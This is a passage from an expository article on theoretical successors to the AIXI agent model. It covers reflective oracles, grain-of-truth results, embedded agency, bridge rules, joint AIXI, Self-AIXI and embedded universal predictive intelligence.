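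This partly supports Bensinger's suspicion that AIXI, after surviving for a long time, would expect to keep surviving. But the theorem covers only the actions AIXI takes. If an agent always stays away from a cliff, its survival is no evidence about what would happen if it jumped, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

The 2016 paper therefore rebuts the claim that AIXI can't represent the end of its percepts. But AIXI remains outside the world, and the theorems don't connect the end of its percepts with a particular computer. The value of 0 also depends on interpreting that end as death, and would no longer apply under Wyeth and Hutter's later proposal to interpret it as ignorance.

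### Two agents that must predict each other

The remaining problem is that AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI itself. This is easiest to see with two agents. Suppose A and B each try to predict the other by simulating it. A's simulation of B then has to simulate A, which simulates B again, and neither agent ever finishes. Two AIXIs are no better off because AIXI is uncomputable, so neither is among the other's hypotheses.

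They lack a grain of truth, the condition that AIQI also had to meet. Here it requires each agent to assign a positive probability, however small, to what the others are actually doing. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if players of an infinitely repeated game have a grain of truth and choose optimally given their beliefs, they approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain noticeably by changing its policy alone.

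It is hard to find a large set of policies in which everyone has a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some step t, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply is a policy of the same type, so both beliefs can be right. But if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be a policy that neither of them considered.

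Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had found a way to stop the endless simulation. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes the device that Kim and Lee later used for AIQI. It answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the device. The device must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the device may answer at random.

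The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose A and B each show heads or tails on a coin. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Each asks the device whether the other is more likely to show heads than tails. If the device predicts heads for B, A shows heads. The device must then predict heads for A, so B shows tails, and the prediction about B was wrong. Predicting tails for B fails in the same way. The only consistent solution is for both players to show heads exactly half the time, with the device answering at random. This is also the game's Nash equilibrium.

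The 2015 proof shows that such a device exists mathematically, but not how to approximate one. Leike and colleagues supplied a method. Their algorithm works through longer and longer lists of questions, giving each answer to a limited precision, and backtracks whenever a set of answers is inconsistent. The answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. The device is also weaker than one that solves the halting problem, because its random answers reveal too little information.

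With this device, Leike and colleagues built a set of policies that includes every computable policy and the best replies to beliefs about the set itself. The central result, stated in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, is that if an agent's prior over environments that can use the device is approximable from below, its best policy can also be computed with the device. The agent's hypotheses then include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind.

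This solves the problem that the agent's hypotheses leave out the agent itself, provided the agent has access to a reflective oracle. In an unknown environment, however, an agent that simply maximizes expected reward may still explore too little, as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior. The proof of convergence to approximate equilibria therefore covers agents that use Thompson sampling instead. There are also many reflective oracles and no known reason to prefer one, so the choice of oracle is arbitrary, like the choice of reference machine.

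The theorem doesn't cover damage to the agent, because a world can contain agents like AIXI without being able to alter them. Wyeth and Hutter still regard AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. Their main reservation is that it assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

### From "Embedded Agency" to bridge rules

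"Embedded Agency" (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) gathered these difficulties into a research programme. It contrasts an agent that plays its world like a video game with one that lives inside its world. The agent inside is smaller than the world it must model, is made of the same material, and has no clear line separating its inputs and outputs from everything else. It may also need to reason about changing itself. The essay, which proves no new theorem, describes the boundary as a single difficulty that affects decision-making, modelling the world, building trustworthy successors and keeping an agent's own parts from working against it.

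In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel explained how the boundary between agent and environment makes the true hypothesis longer. The laws of physics don't specify where a particular observer is. To predict a robot's camera images, a hypothesis needs those laws plus a "bridge rule" that locates the robot and translates the state of the world into pixels. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws themselves. AIXI gives more weight to shorter hypotheses, so these extra bits reduce the weight of the true one.

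The boundary also makes some events seem more important than they are. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. This is easy to describe in terms of pixels, so the hypothesis "when everything goes black, the rules change" needs few extra bits. If it needs 15, it starts with about 1/33,000 of the weight of the hypothesis that nothing special happens. A towel on a camera is complicated to describe in terms of atoms, and there is no reason to expect it to change physics.

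Kosoy and Appel replaced AIXI's hypotheses with joint beliefs about the physical world and the results of computations. A mathematical operation determines which computations the physical world is running, and the agent locates itself wherever its own source code is running. This directly addresses the boundary between agent and environment. At publication, they had worked out only the basic mathematics, for finite sets, and had not proved that such an agent learns faster or better than one like AIXI.

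### Treating actions as part of the world

A more direct remedy is to leave AIXI almost unchanged and let it predict its own actions along with its percepts, as one long sequence. People had usually assumed that this fails, and in 2025 Wyeth and Hutter tested that assumption. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's method to the whole history, then picks the action after which it expects the most reward.

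The joint predictor can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some infinite sequences of actions, it never becomes reliably confident about the next percept, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of percepts falls to zero.

A small correction removes this failure. If the predictor rescales its probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, it learns any deterministic, computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. The wrong percept therefore becomes negligible relative to the right one. The uncorrected predictor must fail because it keeps assigning probability to no percept arriving, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the agent's death.

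Both theorems treat the actions as if an opponent had picked them to confuse the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter made this assumption because joint AIXI is still not one of its own hypotheses, so they could not guarantee how well it would predict itself. The sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and joint AIXI may never choose one. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would behave well in ordinary environments, or whether the correction helps in environments that involve chance.

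### Agents that predict themselves

Elliot Catt and colleagues had proposed a different approach in 2023 with Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead. For every later step, it predicts its own action instead of assuming it will take the best one. In the cosmic ray example, if the agent has learned that it chooses badly after damage to its memory, it can expect a reward of 0.3 per step without the shield and 0.6 with it, so it will give up some reward to get the shield.

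Self-AIXI needs beliefs about itself that its own behaviour doesn't contradict. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2016 work and uses reflective oracles to construct such beliefs.

Self-AIXI still treats its policy and its environment as two independent unknowns. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues including Hutter, November 2025) removes this separation. Each hypothesis in its framework is a whole "universe", which includes the agent, its way of learning and any other agents. The agent's actions are therefore evidence about the rest of the universe.

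A preference for short programs makes this evidence strong. Suppose that describing an agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing two unrelated agents takes 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes 1,000 bits and perhaps 20 more for an instruction to copy. Before seeing any evidence, the agent therefore gives a universe with copies 2^980 times as much weight as one with unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

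An agent with such beliefs can cooperate with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using the reasoning that Yudkowsky had said AIXI could not use and that Dai had questioned.

Meulemans and colleagues also proved that agents of this kind approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about the universe and about how its behaviour relates to that of other agents. The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that the real universe, agents included, is among each agent's hypotheses. They used reflective oracles to build a set of hypotheses that meets this condition and still includes every computable universe.

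An agent's beliefs about what others would do if it acted differently are subjective and may be false. If it never acts differently, it may never find out. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has the same weakness. Two agents could also be less alike than their preference for short programs leads them to expect, and an agent that cooperates because it expects the other to be similar can lose to one that doesn't cooperate.

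This framework goes further than AIXI's other successors in treating the agent as part of its environment. The agent's hypotheses include the agent itself, and some can describe events that change how it behaves. Meulemans and colleagues also see a resemblance to current AI agents built on large predictive models, which use one network to predict both their observations and their actions. But their universal agent needs unlimited computing power, while a physical agent has to model the world using only a small part of that world's matter.
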